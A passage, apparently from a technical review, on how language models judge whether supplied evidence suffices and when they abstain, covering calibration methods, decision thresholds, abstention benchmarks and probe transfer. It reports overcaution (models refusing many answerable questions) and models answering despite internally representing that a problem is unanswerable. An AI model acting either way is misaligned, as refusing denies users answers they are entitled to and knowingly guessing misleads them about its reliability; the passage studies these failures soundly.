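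The trained model clearly distinguishes the decisive biopsy from the X-ray. It is much less precise when the evidence is incomplete. Its confidence was about 0.5 whether the success rate was 0.2 or 0.4.

Complete evidence doesn't always lead to high confidence. One question asks when the people who first brought slaves to New York came to the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. The three paragraphs identify New Zealand, the Dutch and the arrival of the Dutch navigator Abel Tasman on 13 December 1642. With all three, Qwen3.5-9B got three of ten answers right. The untrained confidence was 0.96 and SuffiCE's was 0.34. On the question about Alaska and the Senate, where the success rate was 0.20, SuffiCE's confidence was 0.19. SuffiCE's confidence was probably closer to the success rate in these two cases than it usually is, since confidence tracked success only weakly among MuSiQue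 inputs with the same kind of evidence.

### Estimating another model's chances

One model can estimate another model's chance of answering correctly. Li and colleagues trained the three Qwen models to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates without showing them its answers. Measured by Brier score, the 27-billion-parameter model predicted these rates at least as well as Kimi itself did on all three datasets. The 4-billion-parameter model did much worse.

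This is useful to somebody who can query a model but can't see its weights or token probabilities. They can grade a sample of its answers and train an open model on the results. The result also suggests that the estimate depends mostly on reading the evidence well and judging how hard the question is, rather than on access to the answering model's internal state. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar when no supporting text was supplied, with one model predicting another's successes almost as well as its own.

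### When the chance is high enough

An estimate of 0.7 doesn't settle whether to answer, because that also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and abstaining earns 0. (From here on, *c* is this cost and *p* is the probability of a correct answer.) The expected payoff of answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, so the system should answer if

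*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

The threshold is 0.5 if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, 0.8 if the penalty is four times the reward, and 0.9 if it is nine times the reward.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 4, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B would answer the Hirschsprung case from the history alone, because its confidence of 0.96 is above the threshold of 0.8. Its real success rate is 0.2, so the expected score is 0.2 − 0.8 × 4 = −3.0. With SuffiCE, the system would wait for the biopsy. But if the penalty is 1, SuffiCE's confidence of 0.51 after the X-ray is just above the new threshold of 0.5, so the system would answer with a real success rate of only 0.4. An error of 0.1 in the estimate makes little difference in most cases but can reverse the decision near the threshold.

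The threshold should be higher when the system can get more evidence. If the alternative to answering is worth *a* points instead of 0, the same calculation gives

*p* > (*a* + *c*) / (1 + *c*).

Suppose a further test would make the answer certain but reduce the score by 0.25 points. Ordering the test is then worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 points, and with *c* = 4 the threshold for answering without it rises from 0.8 to 0.95. A model that is 90% sure should order the test if it can, but answer if its only alternative is to abstain.

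These formulas need calibrated probabilities. If a detector ranks inputs well but its scores aren't calibrated, its developer can instead try different cut-offs on labeled examples and keep the one with the highest total payoff. That cut-off may no longer be right when the kind of question changes. Such a change also affects SuffiCE, as its test across medical datasets in the next section shows.

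### Combining confidence with a verdict on the text

The simplest way to use a classifier of sufficient context is to have the model abstain whenever the classifier labels the text insufficient. Joren and colleagues reject this rule because it would discard correct answers. On standard benchmarks, the leading models they tested correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context.

How bad the rule is depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a model gets 62% of such questions right and the rest wrong, answering gains an average of 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 points per question when the penalty is 1, so abstaining is a poor choice. When the penalty is 4, answering loses an average of 0.90 points per question, so abstaining on all of them is better than answering all of them. Answering only the questions that the model is likely to get right would be better still, but this requires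 a second signal.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label with the model's own confidence. For the open model Gemma 2 27B, they sampled 20 answers per question and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were correct. For Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, where so many requests would have been expensive, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each, and kept the more probable answer. FLAMe, the smaller classifier that reads the text in chunks, supplied the label. A logistic regression then predicted the probability *h* of a wrong answer:

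ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × label,

where the label is 1 for sufficient text and 0 for insufficient text. The system abstains if the predicted risk is above a threshold, and changing the threshold changes the share of questions it answers.

The combination raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. For Gemma on HotpotQA, the gain was more than 10% when the system answered only the questions with the highest estimated chance of a correct answer. For Gemini on the same dataset, it was more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions.

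On MuSiQue, the label didn't help Gemma, and the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so nearly every answer was likely to be wrong whatever the label. Reading in chunks may also have contributed, because it can separate the facts needed to answer a MuSiQue question.

A single weight for sufficiency can't represent every interaction between the text and the model. SuffiCE can learn, for example, that a particular model fails on a certain type of question even with all the evidence. But training it requires graded answers for many versions of each question. Joren and colleagues' regression has only a few parameters to fit, and it works with models that only their developers can retrain.

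### When the system can search or ask

Some systems search several times while they reason, so an error can come from a bad search as well as from misreading a document. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) estimates confidence by disturbing this process and checking whether the answer changes.

The system first produces an answer *r* in the usual way. Their method, R²C, then goes back to a random step and rewords the search query or tells the model that the documents found so far are unhelpful. In some runs, it goes to the final step instead and has the model check its answer. The system continues from there to a new answer *r*_b. After *B* such runs, the confidence is the share that agree with the original:

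confidence = (1/*B*) Σ 1[*r*_b = *r*].

R²C bases its confidence score on how many runs give the same answer as the first, so if three of four match, the confidence is 0.75. Across five systems and several datasets, its average AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.82, more than 5% better than the best earlier methods. Using the score to decide when to abstain improved both abstention measures by about 5%. R²C needed about three extra runs to match methods that used ten. However, the runs can agree on a wrong answer if every search finds the same misleading document.

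Unlike SuffiCE, R²C can only evaluate an answer the system has already produced. Neither method determines whether seeking more information will help. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, tested this on mathematics problems. A model paused during its reasoning and wrote several questions about the problem. A probe read its activations before and after each question and predicted the chance of a correct final answer. If the lowest prediction was 0.6 or less, the model put its most promising question to a "teacher" and rewrote the last step using the reply.

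The probe's predictions were fairly accurate, with Brier scores between 0.121 and 0.157 for three sizes of Qwen3. But the teacher's replies made correct solutions wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another copy of the same model with the same information, so it had no missing facts to supply. A search program or a user might do better. Even so, the result is a reason to measure the value *a* of seeking more information before including it in the threshold.

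### Abstaining too rarely

Without a separate estimator, the model itself decides when to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, which included questions with no known answer, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24% on average, and it got worse even on mathematics and science, the main subjects of such training.

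*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem has no solution but still don't abstain. This fits the earlier experiments where the models' activations distinguished sufficient from insufficient text, but the models answered in both cases. A plausible reason is that training on problems with checkable solutions rewards correct answers and provides little incentive to abstain, since every problem has an answer.

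Giving a model documents can also make it abstain less often. In one comparison by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

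The researchers also tried to train models to abstain directly, by replacing some of the answers in the training data with "I don't know". In many cases the models then gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained. One of them, a Mistral model, sometimes abstained more but gave fewer correct answers.

### Abstaining too often

A model could pass a test of only unanswerable questions by always abstaining, so in *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured both how often models answer unanswerable questions and how often they abstain on answerable ones. They wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese about invented companies and products, together with documents that contain the answers. They then made 60 unanswerable versions, 54 by removing the supporting documents and six by making the documents contradictory or cutting them short.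 They used GPT-5 to translate everything into English.

The table covers some of the 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and averages the results for the two languages:

| Model | Handled unanswerable questions correctly (%) | Abstained on answerable questions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 90.9 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2 | 4.6 |
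| o3 | 82.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7 | 21.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at recognizing unanswerable questions, but it refused to answer a quarter of the answerable ones. It made two or three fewer errors than GPT-5 on the 60 unanswerable questions and abstained on about ten more of the 54 answerable ones. If it would have answered all of those ten or so correctly, its caution is better only when a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Llama-3.1-8B did badly on both kinds of question, so a model that abstains often does not necessarily recognize missing information.

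With so few questions, differences of a few percentage points are unreliable. But Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 20 of the answerable questions in English and only 8 in Japanese. All 15 models also handled the unanswerable questions better in English. But in the study of Arabic Wikipedia, models admitted ignorance less often in English than in Arabic, so there is no simple rule about which language makes models more cautious.

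### Frontier models in autumn 2026

The most recent figures come from a test without documents, so they concern the limits of parametric knowledge rather than insufficient text. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer in the decision rule.

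Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but given its score, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The company also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% and score of 54 imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% wrongly.

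For comparison, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes the results of late 2025, when only four of 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 and had a hallucination rate of 88%. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and rounded:

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained or partly correct (%) | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 4 |
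| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 54 | 41 | 6 | 13 | −109 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | −20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 40 |

From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of correct answers rose by about 5 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers fell by about 36. Most of the increase in score therefore comes from the newer model abstaining where the older one would have made a mistake. The real improvement is probably larger, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

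Of the two newer models, Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good, for instance when a user can check each suggestion quickly. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, Gemini 4 Carbon is better. Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate, at 4%, but it is not among the top three by score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

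## How well the judgements carry over to new kinds of text

Researchers usually test a detector on new examples from the dataset it was trained on. Users bring other questions and documents, and a detector that works on Wikipedia paragraphs may do badly on hospital notes. Testing it on a different dataset helps separate its ability to recognize missing information from its familiarity with patterns in one dataset. For example, *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL* (2024) found that a simple filter for recurring phrases picks out many of the unanswerable questions in EHRSQL, a set of questions to be answered from a database of patient records.

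### Ranking, threshold and meaning

Suppose a higher score from a detector means that information is more likely to be missing. Two news articles with enough information score 2 and 3, and two without enough score 6 and 7, so a threshold of 5 separates them. A developer then tries the detector on contracts.

The ranking may fail. For example, if the sufficient contracts score 4 and 7 and the insufficient ones score 3 and 8, the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold separates the two groups.

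The threshold may also fail even when the ranking is still good. If the sufficient contracts score 8 and 9 and the insufficient ones score 12 and 13, the AUROC is 1, but the old threshold flags all four. Moving it to 10 fixes this, but the developer needs some labeled contracts to find the new value. Detectors that output probabilities can fail similarly if their confidence is too high or too low throughout.

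Finally, the meaning of "sufficient" may change. Suppose a hospital note says that a patient injects insulin every day, and the question is whether the patient has diabetes. A strict reader would call the note insufficient because it never mentions diabetes, but a doctor would answer yes. A detector trained on one standard will appear to make errors when the labels follow the other, even if it applies its own standard correctly.

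*To Adapt or to Annotate* (2022), a study of moving question-answering systems between domains, makes a related distinction. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for any given input stays the same. This can upset both the ranking and the threshold. In what the paper calls label shift, the inputs are of the same kind but their correct outputs differ, as with the note about insulin. (Other authors often call this concept shift, and use "label shift" for a change in how common each label is.)

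### From one set of passages to another

Slobodkin and colleagues trained their classifiers on activations from one dataset and tested them on the others. F1 fell but stayed well above the 15–48 that classifiers reached using only the model's first layer, where the vectors don't yet reflect the passage. The researchers concluded that the classifiers had learned something more general than one dataset's superficial features. However, the first-layer scores are a weak baseline, because labeling every question "unanswerable" would give a higher F1.

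Lavi and colleagues compared this kind of classifier with their single direction on four datasets. On datasets not used in training, the share of unanswerable questions caught fell by an average of 30.2% for the classifier and 7.4% for the direction. These figures overstate the direction's advantage because they leave out false alarms. Measured by F1 averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions, the direction did 1.8–11.9% better than the classifier on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, but the classifier did 8.4–12.2% better on MuSiQue.

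The next table gives some of the direction's results for Llama-3-8B. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of answerable questions accepted, then the percentage of unanswerable questions caught. The original threshold comes from the dataset that supplied the direction, and the new one comes from 800 labeled examples in the test dataset.

| Direction from | Tested on | Original threshold | New threshold |
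| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | 92.9 / 90.5 | 90.9 / 92.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 16.4 / 97.9 | 77.2 / 76.7 |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 99.6 / 18.5 | 87.0 / 78.1 |
| MuSiQue | RepLiQA | 99.9 / 37.0 | 90.7 / 91.0 |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 28.2 / 96.0 | 29.3 / 95.8 |

With its original threshold, the SQuAD 2.0 direction flagged almost every MuSiQue question as unanswerable, so it caught nearly all the questions that really were. The MuSiQue direction flagged too few questions on SQuAD 2.0. MuSiQue questions evidently score higher along these directions whether or not the text contains the answer, perhaps because questions with several steps are harder. In both cases the scores still ranked the questions well, and a new threshold recovered most of the lost accuracy.

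Across all combinations of datasets and both models, new thresholds raised the average F1 from 72.6 to 82.3. With these thresholds, the transferred directions scored only 2.6% lower on average than directions from the test dataset. They were significantly more accurate than the classifier in 21 of 24 comparisons, up from 14 under one of the two statistical tests used. But the classifier kept its old threshold, so these comparisons don't establish that the directions rank questions better than the classifier does.

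The last row of the table is odd because the detector still flags 71% of the answerable questions with the new threshold. By the researchers' own criterion, the distance from a perfect detector, this result (0.708) is no better than flagging half of the questions at random (0.707). The same reset worked in Gemma-3-12B, where the detector classified 74% of each kind of question correctly. For Llama's Natural Questions direction, the reset changed the results on the other two datasets by less than 1.5 percentage points, always toward accepting more questions. A mistake in setting the threshold therefore seems at least as likely as a failure of the ranking.

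All four datasets consist of fairly short texts. The longest are RepLiQA's articles of about 1,000 words, so these tests don't cover long contracts or business reports.

### Other reasons for having no answer

Lavi and colleagues also tested the directions on questions without passages. SelfAware includes questions about opinions, philosophy and unsettled science, and CREPE contains questions from online forums that rest on false assumptions. F1 was 46–57% on SelfAware and 36–46% on CREPE with the original thresholds, and rose to 71–79% and 59–62% with new ones.

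The results on SelfAware may partly reflect writing style. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, separated its answerable questions from its unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.94 using only the words they contained. The answerable questions come from trivia datasets, while the unanswerable ones, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", come from elsewhere. Another dataset of unknowable questions, KUQ, has the same weakness.

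Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on six datasets that cover three reasons for having no answer. In SUM and UMWP, a mathematics problem leaves out necessary information. In SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, the passage lacks a fact. In SelfAware and KUQ, nobody knows the answer. When the researchers trained and tested on the same dataset, the average AUROC was 0.94–0.98 across six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Testing on a different dataset gave these results:

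| Training and test datasets | AUROC across the six models |
| --- | --- |
| SUM and UMWP, either way | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, either way | 0.77–0.90 |
| Mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, either way | 0.38–0.94 |
| Mathematics and MuSiQue, either way | 0.17–0.90 |
| From SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes carried over fairly well when information was missing for the same reason, but were unpredictable when the reason differed. An AUROC of 0.17 is far worse than chance and means that the probe ranks most pairs the wrong way round. The choice of layer also mattered. Scores for transfer between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 at layers chosen using four of the datasets. Adding the other two datasets changed the chosen layer in three models and widened the range to 0.38–0.94. A high score on the training dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the chosen layer will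 work on other datasets.

The transfer in the last row failed partly because the probe had learned vocabulary. When the researchers removed the part of each activation that they could predict from the question's words, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose to 0.77–0.80 in three of the six models but stayed at 0.53–0.63 in the others. It is still unclear whether models represent "nobody knows" separately from "information is missing".

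A change of format alone can make a probe unreliable. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals the conditions of a task one message at a time, and labeled each point by whether the model had been told enough. At the middle and late layers, probes trained on single questions had an AUROC of 0.20–0.55 in three of the four models tested. They also classified the information as sufficient one or two messages too early in 74–98% of conversations.

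Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93. But a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages reached 0.91, so the probes may have added little beyond those words.

### When familiar and unfamiliar questions arrive together

A new threshold can correct a detector when all the inputs come from one new source, but a deployed system often receives a mixture. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) formalized this problem by drawing test questions from

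*p*_test = α *p*_source + (1 − α) *q*_unk,

where *p*_source is the familiar distribution, *q*_unk is an unfamiliar one, and α is usually ½. The question-answering models of the time were overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so a threshold on their confidence would let too many wrong answers through. The set-up therefore gives the developer a small dataset from a third source. This makes it possible to adjust the system using some unfamiliar questions without seeing those in the test.

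When different kinds of text are mixed, a shift in scores between them also worsens the ranking. In the example where contracts score higher than news articles, the AUROC is 1 for each kind of document but 0.75 for all eight texts together. It drops because the sufficient contracts (8 and 9) score higher than the insufficient news articles (6 and 7), which also means that no single threshold is right for both kinds.

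Kamiński and colleagues used probes to decide whether a model should abstain. They trained each probe and set its threshold on kinds of question other than the one it was tested on. In the two models they analyzed in detail, the probe flagged 94–99% of the mathematics questions as unanswerable and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions, although half of each set was unanswerable. Within each dataset, the probe's ranking of questions by answerability was usually better than chance.

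Models that used the probe handled 52–61% of questions correctly, counting both correct answers and justified abstentions. That was better than the 32–43% they achieved without help, but a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary gave 58–66%. Trying other thresholds did not close the gap. Identifying the kind of input first and using a separate threshold for each kind might help, but this requires labeled examples of every kind.

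### Features that exist but are hard to find

A probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 can learn any difference between that dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions, even one specific to the dataset. Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid this problem because they find features without answerability labels. A feature that represented missing information in general should work on every dataset.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this idea on Gemma 2. They used ready-made autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, for layers 20 and 31. For 2,000 examples from SQuAD 2.0, they recorded every feature's strength at the last token and looked for the features that best predicted the label. Each prediction used a single feature:

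prediction = *w* × (strength of the feature) + *b*,

with *w* and *b* fitted to the SQuAD 2.0 examples. They then applied the best features, without refitting, to four other datasets. For comparison, they trained ordinary linear probes on all the components of the activation.

On SQuAD 2.0 itself, the best features at layer 31 had an accuracy of about 80%, compared with about 90% for the probes. The results on the other datasets were uneven:

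| Test | Example without an answer | Result at layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about one sentence | "Showed the arrest of the prime suspect." Where was the arrest? | A few of the best features matched the probe |
| Yes/no questions | A question paired with a similar question's passage | The features did badly |
| Equations | *n* = 17, *u* = 38; what is *n* × *t*? | Several features and the probe did well |
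| Celebrities | The age of an actor with an invented name | A few features did well, the probe badly |

At layer 20, results were generally worse, even on equations. Yet when the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found features with an accuracy above 80% on every one, which they had missed when searching with SQuAD 2.0. Using up to five features together improved accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, but not on the other datasets. Searching with the yes/no questions often gave much worse results, possibly because that dataset contains only one kind of missing information.

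Every dataset therefore had useful features, but no single feature necessarily worked for all of them. "Answerable" also means something different in the celebrity test. Its prompt mentions an article about Gerard Butler, a well-known actor, or about someone with an invented name such as Tania Scott, and asks whether the model knows their age. The text doesn't give the age in either case, so both contexts are insufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A perfect detector of information missing from the text would give both the same label and fail the test, although a feature for familiar names could pass it.

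Heindrich and colleagues trained ten linear probes on different samples of SQuAD 2.0. The probes' directions were very similar, but their accuracy on other datasets varied widely, so transfer results from a single probe are weak evidence. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference to either the probes or the features.

### Whether correctness depends on the skill

Probes that predict whether an answer is correct have a similar problem. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues tested them on ten tasks. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the probes carried over between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but not between very different ones.

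Armstrong and colleagues found much the same with their direction from wrong answers to correct ones. They took the direction derived from school science questions and used it on other multiple-choice tests. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing by probability:

| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
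| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Choosing a plausible end to a passage | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The direction usually helped on factual questions, even those about history, but made the models worse at choosing a plausible ending. The method caused part of that failure, because a direction derived from that same kind of task also made two of the three models worse.

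Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by the angles between directions. The directions for science, biology and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular in most models, which suggests that models represent correctness differently in each kind of task. But the angle doesn't reliably predict transfer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions had a cosine similarity below 0.16, yet the science direction raised accuracy in biology by 20 points. A direction derived from biology questions didn't raise it at all, perhaps because only 10–30 were available per subject. A direction estimated from so few questions may be noisy, which could make it look unrelated to the science direction even if the two are related.

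### Moving SuffiCE between two clinical datasets

Li and colleagues tested whether SuffiCE, which trains a model to predict its own success rate, carries over between MIMIC and MedQA. Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate is 81% on MIMIC, where it chooses among four diseases, and 50% on MedQA, where it has to name the disease without being given options.

| Training and test | Confidence | Brier score | AUROC |
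| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC to MedQA | Untrained | 0.268 | 0.746 |
| | Trained on MIMIC | 0.189 | 0.779 |
| | Trained on MedQA | 0.107 | 0.815 |
| MedQA to MIMIC | Untrained | 0.124 | 0.689 |
| | Trained on MedQA | 0.167 | 0.746 |
| | Trained on MIMIC | 0.098 | 0.819 |

Training on either dataset improved the ranking on the other, by a little under half as much as training and testing on the same dataset. The Brier score improved when the model was trained on MIMIC and tested on MedQA, but got worse the other way round. Each time, the model's confidence stayed close to the success rate on the dataset it had trained on, so after training on MedQA it was too cautious on MIMIC. Even with a perfect ranking, confidence that averages 0.3 too low gives a Brier score of at least 0.3² = 0.09.

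Platt scaling with graded cases from the test domain gave Brier scores of 0.110 on MIMIC and 0.134 on MedQA, both better than the transferred estimator's. Graded cases from the test domain therefore helped calibration more than training on a different domain did. Rescaling the transferred estimator's confidence might work better still, since that would keep its improved ranking.

SuffiCE's learned judgements about the effect of additional evidence carried over less reliably. On MedQA, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rate was 0.37 without training, 0.40 after training on MIMIC and 0.63 after training on MedQA. This is probably because MIMIC covers only four abdominal diseases, while MedQA covers many others. MedQA's ordinary test already requires some transfer, because none of its diagnoses appear in the training cases.

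### Hospital notes and radiology reports

Whether a clinical note has enough information to answer a question can depend on the reader, because doctors bring medical knowledge that the notes leave out. In *Adapting and evaluating a deep learning language model for clinical why-question answering* (2019), a physician reviewed 100 questions that had an answer in the dataset but that the best model got wrong. In 8 cases, the text didn't contain the dataset's answer or didn't support it without prior medical knowledge. Another 6 questions were too vague, such as "why did the patient have removal?", and in 6 cases the model's answer was as good as the dataset's.

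Models can also do well on clinical notes by memorizing frequent pairs of questions and answers. In *Effects of Information Masking in the Task-Specific Finetuning*, Moon, He and Fan (2022) tried to discourage this in BERT by replacing some or all of the key medical terms in its training examples with a dummy word. Replacing 20% of the terms raised accuracy by about 0.01–0.02, and the benefit carried over to a different collection of notes. Replacing all of them lowered accuracy by about 0.10. The experiment measured correct answers, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a model can recognize missing information.

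Even within one patient's records, some questions are much easier to answer than others. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) describes a three-patient pilot in which a model looked for information that a clinical registry needed. The model could answer questions about laboratory results from 79% of the documents it had identified for them, but questions about the episode of care from only 40%.

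The share of documents that are insufficient affects how far a warning can be trusted. Suppose a detector catches 80% of insufficient documents and wrongly flags 20% of sufficient ones. If 60% of the documents are insufficient, 86% of its warnings are correct. If only 21% are insufficient, 52% of the same detector's warnings are correct.

Radiology provides a more natural test than most datasets. For RadQA, physicians wrote questions after seeing why a patient had been sent for a scan, but before reading the report. About a quarter of the test questions turned out to have no answer in it. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, gave 614 of these questions to 13 general-purpose models. Five of them illustrate the range:

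| Model | Answered unanswerable questions (%) | Abstained on answerable questions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.7 | 6.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 18.2 | 20.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick had almost the same overall F1 (0.717 and 0.710), but Maverick answered nearly twice as many of the unanswerable questions. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may differ mostly in their threshold for answering, since one made fewer mistakes on answerable questions and the other made fewer on unanswerable ones. Ministral made more mistakes than Opus on both, so changing its threshold alone wouldn't make it match Opus.

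Sinha and McDonald also tried adding three worked examples to the prompt, two with answerable questions and one with an unanswerable question. The unanswerable question asked about gallbladder stones, while the report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. Adding this third example made 12 of the 13 models abstain more often on answerable questions. Together, the models withdrew 272 answers to such questions, and about three-quarters of those answers had been at least half right by F1. The models also gave a net 55 fewer answers to unanswerable questions, with a single model accounting for most of the reduction. The example had apparently raised the models' threshold for answering without making them better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

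Comparing models worked better. When the researchers kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also chosen to answer, the share of unanswerable questions that received an answer fell by 4 percentage points, with no detectable change in F1. They chose the required number of models using half of the reports and measured the effect on the other half. A hospital would still need some labeled reports to choose that number, and the budget to run several models on each question.
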